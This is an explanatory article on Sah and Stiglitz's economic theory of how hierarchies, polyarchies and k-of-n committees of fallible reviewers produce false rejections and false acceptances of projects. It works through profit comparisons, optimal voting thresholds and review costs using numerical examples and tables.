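# Hierarchies and Polyarchies: How the Arrangement of Fallible Reviewers Shapes Errors in Accepting and Rejecting Projects

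## What are hierarchies and polyarchies in this literature?

In the economics of organization, a hierarchy is an arrangement of reviewers in which a project goes ahead only if every reviewer, one after another, accepts it. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one reviewer accepts it. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz gave the words these meanings in the mid-1980s to study how the mistakes of individual decision makers add up to the mistakes of a whole firm or economy. Their first result was that the same people reject more good projects in a hierarchy and accept more bad ones in a polyarchy.

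### Where the question came from

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, were concerned with whole economies. By "architecture" they meant how the decision-making units fit together, who gathers which information, and who tells what to whom. Standard theory covered little of this. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, described the textbook account, in which a manager looks up the right production technique in a book of blueprints and nobody makes mistakes in gathering information, passing it on or deciding. The Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem, a well-known result of that tradition, holds that a competitive capitalist economy and a decentralized socialist economy that uses prices are equivalent. Sah and Stiglitz objected that the models behind the theorem left out the most important differences between the two systems. Stiglitz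 (1989), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, a lecture on the research programme, blamed the way economists had posed the problem. They had assumed fixed resources and preferences and a single allocation to be worked out once, so it hardly mattered who decided or how.

Sah and Stiglitz started from the premise that everyone makes errors of judgment. If one firm in a market turns down a profitable idea for a new product, another may still take it up, but if a single bureau makes all such decisions, an idea it turns down stays unused. A market also gives unprofitable ideas more chances to be accepted. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the working paper that preceded the 1986 article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) claimed only that polyarchy and hierarchy are "suggestive" of a market-oriented and a bureaucracy-oriented economy, respectively. They knew that large firms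 in a market deal with one another as a polyarchy while each is somewhat like a hierarchy inside, and they expected the analysis to apply within corporations too.

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gave two examples. When photocopying became technically feasible, almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see an attractive market for it; Xerox was the exception. Two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial derivatives, later a landmark of the field, before one of them accepted it. If there had been only one company or one journal, its rejection might well have been final. These examples are only illustrations, because Sah picked successes after the fact and nobody keeps a comparable list of bad products and papers that were accepted on the second try.

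Both words have other meanings that can mislead. In this literature, the higher level of a hierarchy reviews the projects that the lower level has accepted, and a project needs both approvals. The levels do not give or take orders, as they would in a hierarchy in the ordinary sense of a chain of command. Some economists also used "hierarchy" for a central authority that is free to choose any structure. Sah and Stiglitz thought that definition useless, because an authority that can always pick the better structure comes out ahead by definition. The political scientist Robert Dahl used "polyarchy" in an unrelated sense, for a form of government in which several people hold power.

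### Projects, reviewers and errors

A project is anything that someone has to accept or reject, such as an investment, an idea, a loan application or a piece of delegated work. A reviewer is a person, an office or a program that gives one verdict on a project. Sah and Stiglitz call a reviewer a "screen", or a "firm" when discussing markets and a "bureau" when discussing bureaucracies. They suggest picturing a screen as a black box that flashes a light when it classifies a project as good.

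In the simplest version there are only two types of project. A good one brings a gain of z1 if accepted, and a bad one brings a loss of z2 (both are positive numbers). The stream of projects that arrives for review is the portfolio, and α is the share of good projects in it. A reviewer cannot observe the type directly. It accepts a good project with probability p1 and a bad project with probability p2, where

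1 > p1 > p2 > 0.

The middle inequality means that reviewers have some ability to tell good from bad, and the outer two mean that this ability is imperfect.

A single reviewer rejects a good project with probability 1 − p1, which is a false rejection, and accepts a bad project with probability p2, which is a false acceptance. Sah and Stiglitz call these Type-I and Type-II errors, and management researchers call them omission and commission errors. The numbering may look reversed to readers who know it from medical testing, where a false alarm is the Type-I error. Here the hypothesis under test is that the project is good, so rejecting a good project is the Type-I error.

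One further number sums up the portfolio. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, define

β = (1 − α)z2 / (αz1),

which is the expected loss from the bad projects relative to the expected gain from the good ones if the organization accepted everything. Take 100 projects, of which 25 are good and gain 2 each while 75 are bad and lose 1 each. The good ones bring in 50, the bad ones cost 75, and β is 1.5. At β = 1, accepting everything without review breaks even. Below 1 it makes a profit, and above 1 it makes a loss. β has no effect on the chance that a structure accepts a given good project or a given bad one, but it goes a long way towards settling which structure earns more.

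The probabilities p1 and p2 are themselves a shorthand. A reviewer who forms a rough estimate of a project's value has to decide how high the estimate must be, and the lowest estimated value at which the reviewer accepts is the reservation level. Raising it lowers p1 and p2 together, which means fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. The basic model leaves this choice out. Its main assumptions are these:

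- **Independent errors.** Once the type of a project is given, one reviewer's verdict has no bearing on the chance that another reviewer accepts it.
- **Shared objectives.** All reviewers want the same thing, and they disagree only because their judgments differ.
- **Yes-or-no messages.** A reviewer passes on a verdict, without the evidence or the reasons behind it.
- **Fixed error rates.** Every reviewer has the same p1 and p2, whatever the structure and whatever the reviewer's place in it.

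The third assumption represents the general difficulty of telling another person everything one knows. Stiglitz said in his lecture that he could not give his audience a "dump" of what was in his brain. The second assumption keeps incentives out of the model. Sah and Stiglitz considered incentives important, but other economists had already studied them at length, and they wanted to show that organizations can perform badly even when everyone in them means well.

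### Reviewers in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz borrow a distinction from electrical engineering. In a hierarchy, reviewers are arranged in series, like switches that current must pass through one after another. In a polyarchy, they are arranged in parallel, like switches any one of which can carry the current.

As a running example, suppose a reviewer working alone accepts 80% of good projects (p1 = 0.8) and 30% of bad ones (p2 = 0.3).

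In a hierarchy of two, the lower reviewer sees every project, discards some and forwards the rest to the higher reviewer. If each accepts a given project with probability p, the project passes both reviews with probability p². For a good project this probability is 0.8² = 0.64, and for a bad one it is 0.3² = 0.09.

In a polyarchy of two, a project arrives at one of the reviewers at random. With probability p that reviewer accepts it, and the matter ends there. With probability 1 − p the reviewer rejects it, and it goes to the other, who accepts it with probability p. The total is

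p + (1 − p)p = 1 − (1 − p)².

A polyarchy of two reviewers rejects a project only if both reviewers reject it. If each independently rejects a good project with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.7, the polyarchy accepts a good project with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. In this model, neither reviewer sees the same project twice, so the Black-Scholes paper, which a journal accepted after first rejecting it, fits only loosely.

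By the same reasoning, n reviewers in series accept a project with probability pⁿ, and n in parallel accept it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Two in series | 64% | 9% |
| Two in parallel | 96% | 51% |
| Three in series | 51.2% | 2.7% |
| Three in parallel | 99.2% | 65.7% |
| Five in series | 32.8% | 0.2% |
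| Five in parallel | 99.97% | 83.2% |

Adding reviewers makes a hierarchy accept fewer projects and a polyarchy accept more. With enough reviewers, a hierarchy accepts almost nothing, and a polyarchy accepts almost everything, good or bad.

The formulas assume that reviewers make errors independently, which excludes cases such as two reviewers falling for the same bad project for the same reason. Their verdicts still tend to agree, because both are responding to the same project. In a portfolio with equal numbers of good and bad projects, a single reviewer accepts 55% of what arrives, but the second reviewer in a hierarchy accepts about 66% of what the first one forwards, since the first has already removed many of the bad projects. Relaxing the independence assumption changes the results considerably.

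Why a polyarchy always accepts more is easiest to see by subtracting one formula from the other:

[1 − (1 − p)²] − p² = 2p(1 − p).

This is the probability that the two reviewers would disagree. Both structures make the same decision when the reviewers agree, but if only one would accept a project, a polyarchy accepts it and a hierarchy rejects it. In the example, reviewers split on 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. These are the gaps between the hierarchy's and the polyarchy's acceptance rates, which are 64% and 96% for good projects and 9% and 51% for bad ones. In Sah's terms, a polyarchy gives a project a second chance, while a hierarchy puts a second hurdle in its way.

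The quantity 2p(1 − p) is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the result does not depend on the particular numbers. Sah and Stiglitz also let projects vary continuously in value x, with an acceptance probability p(x) that rises with x. The same subtraction works at each x, so a polyarchy still accepts more good projects and more bad projects, wherever one draws the line between them. With more than two reviewers, the gap in acceptance probability becomes the probability that the verdicts are not unanimous.

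Which structure is better depends on the gains from good projects and the losses from bad ones. Out of 100 good and 100 bad projects, the hierarchy in the example accepts 73, of which 64 (88%) are good. The polyarchy accepts 147, of which 96 (65%) are good. The polyarchy therefore accepts 32 more good projects than the hierarchy, but also 42 more bad ones.

If reviewers were perfect (p1 = 1 and p2 = 0), they would never disagree, and both structures would accept every good project and no bad one. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an earlier version of the paper, pointed out that much of economics had assumed this by treating the projects worth selecting and the projects actually selected as the same set. The two structures would also make identical decisions if reviewers were always wrong. If reviewers guess by flipping a coin, though, two in series accept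 a quarter of all projects and two in parallel accept three quarters, and neither structure sorts good projects from bad ones.

The formulas for the chance of acceptance hold whether reviews happen in sequence or all at once, though the timing affects cost and delay. Sah and Stiglitz contrast journal editors, who consider a manuscript one after another, with book publishers, who may consider it at the same time. Both structures can therefore be compared to a committee, in which n reviewers all judge the project and it passes if at least k of them accept it. A hierarchy has the same acceptance rule as a committee that requires all n votes, and a polyarchy has the same rule as one that requires a single vote, though both usually need fewer reviews than a committee.

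### When acceptance is the default

So far a project has needed somebody's approval to go ahead. In many organizations, a project instead goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Sah and Stiglitz call these acceptance rules and veto rules, and changing from one to the other makes each structure behave like the other.

A two-level hierarchy that blocks only the projects both levels veto accepts projects at the same rate as a polyarchy in which one acceptance is enough. Each level independently vetoes a given project with probability 1 − p, so both veto it with probability (1 − p)², and it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)². In the example, both levels veto a bad project 49% of the time, so 51% of bad projects go ahead. Similarly, two parallel units that can each stop a project accept projects at the same rate as an ordinary hierarchy. Each unit independently vetoes a project with probability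 1 − p, so the probability that neither objects and the project goes ahead is p².

The errors to expect therefore depend on what happens when reviewers disagree about a project, and an organization chart alone doesn't show this. For example, a company may look hierarchical because it sends every purchase through a department head and then a finance office. But if a purchase goes through unless both of them object, the company will make the errors of a polyarchy.

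The equivalence covers which projects get through and, for two parallel units with a veto each, the number of reviews, but not the messages reviewers have to send. Firms in an ordinary polyarchy don't need to communicate with one another, because each can go ahead with any project it accepts. If either of two units can stop a project, each has to tell the other what it has vetoed. In a hierarchy that requires two vetoes to stop a project, the lower level has to report its vetoes upwards. Sah and Stiglitz note that a polyarchy that works by acceptance may have an advantage over the other forms if such messages are costly.

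## Which earns more when reviewers' error rates are fixed?

A polyarchy earns more than a hierarchy only if the extra good projects it accepts bring in more than the extra bad ones lose. Sah and Stiglitz compared the expected profits of the two structures, assuming that both had the same portfolio and equally able reviewers and could take on any number of projects. They also assumed that the cost of reviewing depends only on the number of reviewers, which makes it the same for both.

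### The profit difference

If a structure accepts good projects with probability f1 and bad ones with probability f2, its expected profit per arriving project is

αz1·f1 − (1 − α)z2·f2.

With two reviewers, the polyarchy's acceptance probability exceeds the hierarchy's by 2p(1 − p), for good and bad projects alike. The polyarchy's profit minus the hierarchy's is therefore

2[αz1·p1(1 − p1) − (1 − α)z2·p2(1 − p2)].

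The z1 term is the gain from good projects that only the polyarchy accepts, and the z2 term is the loss from bad projects that only the polyarchy accepts.

In the running example, each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If half the projects are good, and a good project gains 1 while a bad one loses 1, the hierarchy earns 0.5 × 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.275 per arriving project, and the polyarchy earns 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.225. The formula gives the same gap, 2(0.5 × 0.16 − 0.5 × 0.21) = −0.05.

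Dividing through by αz1 shows that the polyarchy earns more exactly when

β < p1(1 − p1) / [p2(1 − p2)].

The share of good projects and the size of the gains and losses thus affect the choice only through β. For these reviewers, the right-hand side is 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76, so the hierarchy earns more when β = 1.

### Projects with one acceptance and one rejection

Sah and Stiglitz explain the formula by imagining that both reviewers examine every project. If both accept, the organization should go ahead, and if both reject, it should not, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask them. The two structures differ only in how they treat projects that one reviewer accepts and the other rejects, so the difference above equals the expected profit from accepting all such projects. The choice between the structures therefore depends only on whether these projects are worth taking on average.

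With 100 good and 100 bad projects in the example, 32 good and 42 bad ones get one acceptance and one rejection, so accepting all of these would lose 10. The two votes don't cancel out because these reviewers are lenient. They accept a good project 2.7 times as often as a bad one and reject a bad project 3.5 times as often as a good one, so a rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance. A project with one of each is therefore good only 43% of the time.

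The condition becomes simpler when β = 1, as it does when gains and losses are equal and half the projects are good. The polyarchy then wins if p1(1 − p1) is larger than p2(1 − p2), and

p1(1 − p1) − p2(1 − p2) = (p1 − p2)(1 − p1 − p2).

Since p1 is larger than p2, the sign depends on the last bracket, which is positive when 1 − p1 > p2. A polyarchy therefore earns more exactly when a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. In that case, giving rejected projects a second review earns more than requiring a second approval for accepted ones.

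Better reviewers can favour either structure. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the polyarchy's extra gain from good projects is largest when p1 is one half, and its extra loss from bad projects is largest when p2 is one half, because reviewers disagree most often at those rates. Suppose the reviewers in the example accept 90% of good projects instead of 80%. Both structures earn more, but the hierarchy's lead grows from 0.05 to 0.12, because fewer good projects depend on the polyarchy's second review. If the reviewers instead improve by accepting only 10% of bad projects, both structures earn more, and the polyarchy moves ahead by 0.07.

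### How the winner changes with the portfolio

The polyarchy's profits improve relative to the hierarchy's when a larger share of projects is good, or when good projects gain more relative to what bad ones lose. The table shows the expected profit per arriving project for different shares of good projects, with the same reviewers as in the example and gains and losses still at 1.

| Share of good projects (α) | Two in series | One reviewer | Two in parallel |
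|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.017 | −0.190 | −0.363 |
| 30% | 0.129 | 0.030 | −0.069 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| 70% | 0.421 | 0.470 | 0.519 |
| 90% | 0.567 | 0.690 | 0.813 |

The polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy once the share of good projects, α, exceeds about 57%, the point where 0.16α = 0.21(1 − α). This break-even share depends heavily on the stakes. It would be 12% if a good project gained ten times what a bad one lost, and about 93% if a bad project lost ten times what a good one gained.

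The break-even share also depends on the reviewers. If stricter reviewers accept 40% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, and gains and losses are 1, the polyarchy earns more when at least 17% of projects are good. Sah and Stiglitz report that, over a range of portfolios, a polyarchy generally does better with strict reviewers who discriminate well, and a hierarchy does better with lenient reviewers who discriminate poorly.

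They plot the comparison with p1 on one axis and p2 on the other. At β = 1, the line p1 + p2 = 1 separates strict reviewers, for whom a polyarchy is better, from lenient ones, for whom a hierarchy is better. If good projects become rarer or less valuable, the boundary bends into a hyperbola and the polyarchy's region shrinks towards the edge where p2 is zero. At β = 1.5, for example, a hierarchy is better whenever a reviewer accepts more than about 21% of bad projects, however many good ones that reviewer accepts. If good projects become more common or more valuable, the hierarchy's region shrinks towards the opposite edge, where p1 is one and reviewers never reject a good project.

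Sah and Stiglitz caution against drawing strong conclusions from such one-at-a-time changes. Reviewers who face a worse portfolio would probably become stricter, and in an example where reviewers set their standards optimally, the polyarchy earns more when good projects are the minority.

### Compared with a single reviewer

In every row of the table, the single reviewer earns exactly the average of the two structures. This is no accident of the numbers. Averaging the acceptance probabilities of a hierarchy and a polyarchy gives

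½[p² + 1 − (1 − p)²] = p,

which is the acceptance probability of one reviewer. It holds for good and bad projects alike, and expected profit is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the single reviewer's profit also lies midway. Before review costs, then, adding a second reviewer in the better structure always raises profit, and adding one in the worse structure always lowers it by the same amount. Only at the break-even point does the second reviewer make no difference.

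This is because the structure determines which projects get a second review. Out of 100 good and 100 bad projects, the first reviewer in the example accepts 80 good ones and 30 bad ones. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer reviews these 110 and rejects 16 good and 21 bad, which raises profit by 5. In a polyarchy, the second reviewer reviews the 90 rejected projects, 20 good and 70 bad, and accepts 16 good and 21 bad, which lowers profit by 5. The numbers match because a project, whether good or bad, is as likely to be accepted by the first reviewer and rejected by the second as it is to be rejected by the first and accepted by the second.

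Adding a second approval step "to be safe" can therefore leave an organization worse off than letting one person decide, even when the extra reviewer is unpaid. With 70% good projects, the second approval in the example cuts profit from 0.470 to 0.421. The hierarchy would still have the highest success rate among accepted projects, with 94% of them good against 81% for the polyarchy, so a manager who looked only at that rate would pick the structure that earns less.

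Neither structure is worth using if too few or too many projects are good. In the example, when fewer than about 12% are good, even a project that both reviewers accept loses money on average, so it is better to reject everything. When more than about 92% are good, even a project that both reviewers reject is worth taking, so it is better to accept everything. The hierarchy is the best way to use two verdicts between 12% and 57%, and the polyarchy is best between 57% and 92%. With more than two reviewers, intermediate rules are also possible, such as requiring two acceptances out of three. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on hierarchies and polyarchies, finds that either structure in its pure form is usually suboptimal.

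### Portfolios with many kinds of project

The argument about mixed verdicts carries over to projects whose value x varies continuously and which a reviewer accepts with probability p(x). The polyarchy's profit minus the hierarchy's becomes the average over the portfolio of

2x·p(x)[1 − p(x)],

the value of a project times the probability that reviewers disagree about it.

In this setting, a better portfolio no longer necessarily favours the polyarchy. Suppose a reviewer accepts a project worth 1 with probability 0.7 and a project worth 2 with probability 0.95. The polyarchy's expected profit exceeds the hierarchy's by 0.42 on the less valuable project but by only 0.19 on the more valuable one, which both reviewers will probably accept anyway. Improving the portfolio raises the value of each good project that only the polyarchy accepts, but it also leaves fewer such projects, and either effect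 can be larger. Spreading project values further apart around the same average also has an ambiguous effect. Sah and Stiglitz note that, for some portfolios, one such spread helps the polyarchy while another hurts it.

They get definite answers by restricting the model. If all projects have values close to zero, a generally worse portfolio hurts the polyarchy relative to the hierarchy, as in the two-type model. If reviewers also accept each of these projects less than half the time, a wider spread of values helps the polyarchy.

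Another restriction is to let the acceptance probability rise in a straight line with value:

p(x) = p̄ + b(x − µ).

Here µ is the average value in the portfolio, p̄ is the probability that a reviewer accepts a project of average value, and b measures how sharply reviewers discriminate. Write V for the variance of the values and S for the average of (x − µ)³, which has the same sign as the skewness. The polyarchy's profit minus the hierarchy's is then

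2µ[p̄(1 − p̄) − b²V] + 2[(1 − 2p̄)bV − b²S].

The term containing µ is the average value of a project times the overall probability of a mixed verdict. That probability is positive, so a higher average value favours the polyarchy. The rest of the formula measures whether reviewers disagree more often about better projects or worse ones.

Suppose the portfolio is symmetric with a mean of zero, so that µ and S are both zero. The polyarchy then earns more than the hierarchy if p̄ is below one half and less if it is above. When reviewers reject the average project more often than not, the better projects are closest to an even chance of acceptance, so reviewers disagree most often about them. Lenient reviewers disagree most often about the worse projects.

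With strict reviewers, a polyarchy can earn more than a hierarchy even when the average project loses money, if projects vary enough in value. Suppose the average project loses 0.2, p̄ = 0.3 and b = 0.2. If values are spread evenly from −1.2 to 0.8, the hierarchy earns 0.019 per project and the polyarchy loses 0.006. If they are spread evenly from −1.7 to 1.3, the hierarchy earns 0.066 and the polyarchy 0.114. Sah and Stiglitz show that when reviewers are strict and the portfolio's mean and skewness are zero or negative, more variance and sharper discrimination both favour the polyarchy.

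Negative skewness, meaning a long tail of very bad projects, also favours the polyarchy. The probability of acceptance falls in a straight line as projects get worse, so both reviewers will usually reject a disastrous one. In the two-type model, by contrast, a larger loss z2 with p2 unchanged favours the hierarchy, because it makes a bad project more costly but no easier to recognize. Whether the skewness result applies to real disasters therefore depends on whether reviewers can recognize them in advance.

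In the abstract of their 1984 version, Sah and Stiglitz wrote that the conditions under which polyarchies do better "appear to be more plausible". They argued from common experience that unprofitable ideas far outnumber profitable ones, and that the worst projects can lose much more than the best can earn. When error rates are fixed, these observations only weakly support the claim, because a negative mean favors the hierarchy and negative skewness favors the polyarchy. Which effect is larger depends on how strict the reviewers are and how much projects vary, and Sah and Stiglitz had no data on either. The 1985 abstract omits the remark.

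### When the structure changes what people propose

In all these comparisons, both structures review the same portfolio. But people who develop projects can partly choose what they work on, and the structure affects which projects are profitable for them. Sah and Stiglitz modelled inventors who receive one reward if a project is accepted and a smaller one if it is rejected, and who can produce more good projects only by producing fewer bad ones.

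If inventors get nothing for rejected projects, a hierarchy always gives them the stronger reason to work on good ones. In the running example, a hierarchy accepts a good project about seven times as often as a bad one, while a polyarchy accepts it less than twice as often. Rewards for rejected projects weaken this advantage. With strict reviewers (p1 + p2 < 1), the polyarchy attracts more good projects if the reward for a rejected project, divided by the extra reward for acceptance, exceeds

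p1p2 / (1 − p1 − p2).

For reviewers who accept 40% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, the threshold is under 4%. With the lenient reviewers of the running example, the hierarchy attracts the better portfolio regardless of the rewards. This adds to the hierarchy's lead when half the projects are good.

A hierarchy also has to pay inventors more for each success, because it accepts fewer projects of every kind. In the example, it accepts good projects two thirds as often as the polyarchy does. If inventors earn only when their projects are accepted, the hierarchy must therefore offer one and a half times the reward to make developing a good project equally attractive.

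## How many reviewers are worth paying for, and how many must agree?

With two reviewers, an organization can require one acceptance or two. With three, it can also require a majority. In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz worked out the general case, a committee of n reviewers that requires at least k acceptances. A larger committee can make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the extra reviews cost money.

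### The acceptance probability of a committee

Suppose each of n reviewers independently accepts a project with probability p. The probability that exactly j of them accept it is C(n, j)·pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. The committee accepts the project if j is at least k, so its acceptance probability is the sum

h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j)·pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n.

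Setting k = n leaves only pⁿ, the formula for a hierarchy, and setting k = 1 gives 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for a polyarchy. For two acceptances out of three, the sum is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The reviewers in the running example each accept 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. When a majority of three decides, they accept 89.6% of good projects and 21.6% of bad ones.

Three reviewers deciding by majority vote therefore make fewer false rejections and fewer false acceptances than one reviewer. No hierarchy or polyarchy of the same people can do this, since each reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

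Requiring one more acceptance lowers h for both good and bad projects. Adding a reviewer without changing k raises h for both, because a project has one more chance to collect the acceptances it needs.

### How many acceptances to require

The best k depends on how strongly a given set of verdicts points to a good project. Define

q = p1/p2 and r = (1 − p1)/(1 − p2).

A reviewer accepts a good project q times as often as a bad one, and rejects a good project r times as often as a bad one. In the example, q is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and r is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A good project is qʲrⁿ⁻ʲ times as likely as a bad one to receive j acceptances and n − j rejections.

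Accepting all projects with exactly j acceptances pays if the expected gain from the good ones among them exceeds the expected loss from the bad ones. Since β is the loss from bad projects relative to the gain from good ones before any review, this happens when

qʲrⁿ⁻ʲ > β.

One more acceptance replaces a factor of r, which is below 1, with a factor of q, which is above 1. The left-hand side therefore rises with j, and there is a single cut-off. The best k is the one at which projects with k acceptances are worth taking and projects with k − 1 are not:

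rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹qᵏ⁻¹ ≤ β ≤ rⁿ⁻ᵏqᵏ.

For three reviewers in the running example, the condition gives these ranges. The last column converts β to the share of good projects, assuming a good project gains as much as a bad one loses.

| Acceptances required | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Best when β is between | Best when the share of good projects is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 65.7% | 0.023 and 0.22 | 82% and 98% |
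| Two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 0.22 and 2.03 | 33% and 82% |
| All three | 51.2% | 2.7% | 2.03 and 19 | 5% and 33% |

The organization should accept everything if β is below 0.023, because even a project that all three reviewers reject is then worth taking, and reject everything if β is above 19. At β = 1, with half the projects good and gains and losses of 1, a majority of three earns 0.340 per arriving project, compared with 0.275 for two reviewers in series and 0.250 for one.

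Each boundary in the table is q/r times the one before it, a factor of about 9.3 for these reviewers, so a rough guess at β is often good enough to choose k. A rough guess is less likely to be enough with poor reviewers, because the boundaries are closer together. If reviewers accept 60% of good projects and 50% of bad ones, the factor is only 1.5.

Taking logarithms turns the condition into a formula for k, the subject of Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*. In this report's notation, the version in Koh (2004), *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, is that k is the next whole number above

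[n·ln(1/r) + ln β] / [ln q + ln(1/r)].

For the reviewers in the example, this is about 0.56n + 0.45 ln β. The first term is the effect of committee size. Sah and Stiglitz found that the best k rises with n, but by less than one for each added reviewer. If reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, k should rise by one for every two reviewers added, regardless of the portfolio. The reviewers in the example accept bad projects more often than they reject good ones, so k should rise slightly faster. With nine reviewers and β = 1, the committee should require six acceptances rather than a bare majority of five.

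The second term is the effect of the portfolio, and it doesn't grow with the size of the committee. If the share of good projects falls from 50% to 10%, β rises from 1 to 9 and the best k goes up by about one. That changes the rule for a committee of three from a majority to unanimity, but for a committee of 101 it only raises the required number of acceptances from 57 to 58.

### When simple majority is best

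If the two error rates are equal, so that p2 = 1 − p1, then r = 1/q, and one acceptance exactly offsets one rejection. If β = 1 as well, a project is worth taking whenever acceptances outnumber rejections, so simple majority is optimal. Sah and Stiglitz show that a better portfolio (β below 1) and stricter reviewers (p2 below 1 − p1) favour requiring fewer acceptances than a majority, while a worse portfolio and more lenient reviewers favour requiring more. If the portfolio is good but the reviewers are lenient, or the reverse, the two effects oppose each other and the answer depends on their sizes.

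When reviewers are equally accurate on good and bad projects, improving their accuracy also brings the best rule closer to simple majority. For example, a committee of seven facing a poor portfolio with β = 5 should require five acceptances if its members are right 70% of the time, but only four, a simple majority, if they are right 90% of the time.

Majority voting has an older justification in the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. *Are two better than one* states the theorem for voters who choose independently between two alternatives and who each have the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, and this probability approaches certainty. The theorem also assumes shared objectives, as Sah and Stiglitz do.

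Sah and Stiglitz's committee needs a weaker condition. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of reviewers who accept a good project settles near p1 in a large committee, and the proportion who accept a bad one settles near p2. Any rule with

p1 > k/n > p2

therefore makes almost no mistakes if the committee is large enough. Simple majority meets this condition only if reviewers accept good projects more than half the time and bad ones less than half the time.

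Reviewers who accept 40% of good projects and 5% of bad ones discriminate well, but a simple majority of 101 such reviewers would reject about 98% of good projects. Requiring only 19 acceptances would produce almost no errors of either kind. Majority rule also does poorly with three of these reviewers. At β = 1, it earns 0.172 per project, slightly less than the 0.175 that one reviewer earns alone, while requiring only one acceptance out of three earns 0.321.

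In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush looked for the best voting rule for people who share a goal but may differ in ability. They considered "neutral" rules, which treat the two alternatives alike. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan later generalized several such results in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). Sah and Stiglitz's formula applies to reviewers who are all equally able, though each may be better at recognizing good projects than bad ones, or the reverse. It also treats their error rates as fixed, but members who vote strategically may change their standards when k changes.

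### The cost of a larger committee

If reviews were free, an organization could remove almost all errors by adding reviewers and adjusting k. Sah and Stiglitz therefore think organizations keep making mistakes because reviewing is costly. The table shows profits with the reviewers from the running example when half the projects are good, each good project gains 1, and each bad one loses 1. Perfect selection would earn 0.5 per project.

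| Reviewers | Best k | Profit with free reviews | At 0.01 per review | At 0.02 per review | At 0.03 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.340 | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.368 | 0.328 | 0.288 | 0.248 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.415 | 0.355 | 0.295 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.443 | 0.363 | 0.283 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.260 | 0.160 |

The best committee has eight members and requires five acceptances when a review costs 0.01, six members and four acceptances when it costs 0.02, and three members and two acceptances when it costs 0.03. This agrees with Sah and Stiglitz's more general result that as members become more expensive, the best committee size and the required number of acceptances, k, both fall, with committee size falling by more than k.

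Gradstein, Nitzan and Paroush, in *Collective decision making and the limits on the organization's size* (1990), count the time each decision takes as well as pay, and find that such costs can limit an organization's size even if it can hire managers in a perfect market. *Optimum committee size* considers teams whose competence falls as they grow, so adding members does not necessarily improve a majority's decisions.

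It may still be safer to have too many members than too few. Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, modelled committee members who choose whether to gather costly information and then make the best decision they can with what they have. The optimal size is limited, but any larger committee does better than one that is two members short of the optimum. This result doesn't apply when the organization pays for every member to review every project. In the table, at 0.03 per review, going from three members to ten cuts profit by more than a third.

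An organization may also have to pay members to take their reviews seriously. *Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees* (Teshima, 2024) studies members who can gather information at a cost but don't care whether the decision is right. For any committee size, the cheapest rewards that make them gather information also lead the committee to decide by majority. That is a reason to use majority rule even where Sah and Stiglitz's formula, which omits incentives, gives a different k.

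### Reviewing in turn

A committee of three always uses three reviews. Reviewers who work in turn can stop earlier. In a hierarchy of three, a project reaches the second reviewer with probability p and the third with probability p². The expected number of reviews is therefore 1 + p + p², and for n levels it is

1 + p + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p).

In a polyarchy, a project goes to the next reviewer only after a rejection, so 1 − p replaces p, and n reviewers conduct [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p reviews per project on average. Here are the numbers for three reviewers in the running example.

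| Structure | Reviews per good project | Reviews per bad project | Average if 10% are good | Average if 90% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hierarchy | 2.44 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 2.34 |
| Polyarchy | 1.24 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 1.34 |

A hierarchy needs fewer reviews for bad projects because it usually rejects them early, and a polyarchy needs fewer for good projects because it usually accepts them early. Each structure therefore costs least to run on the kind of portfolio where its decisions are also best.

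A better portfolio favors fewer levels in a hierarchy and more units in a polyarchy. Adding a level to a hierarchy of n levels can only turn acceptances into rejections. It rejects a further share p1ⁿ(1 − p1) of the good projects and p2ⁿ(1 − p2) of the bad ones. If reviews are free, the extra level pays only when β > r·qⁿ. Adding a unit to a polyarchy of n units can only turn rejections into acceptances, and with free reviews it pays only when β < q·rⁿ. A better portfolio has a smaller β, which makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier.

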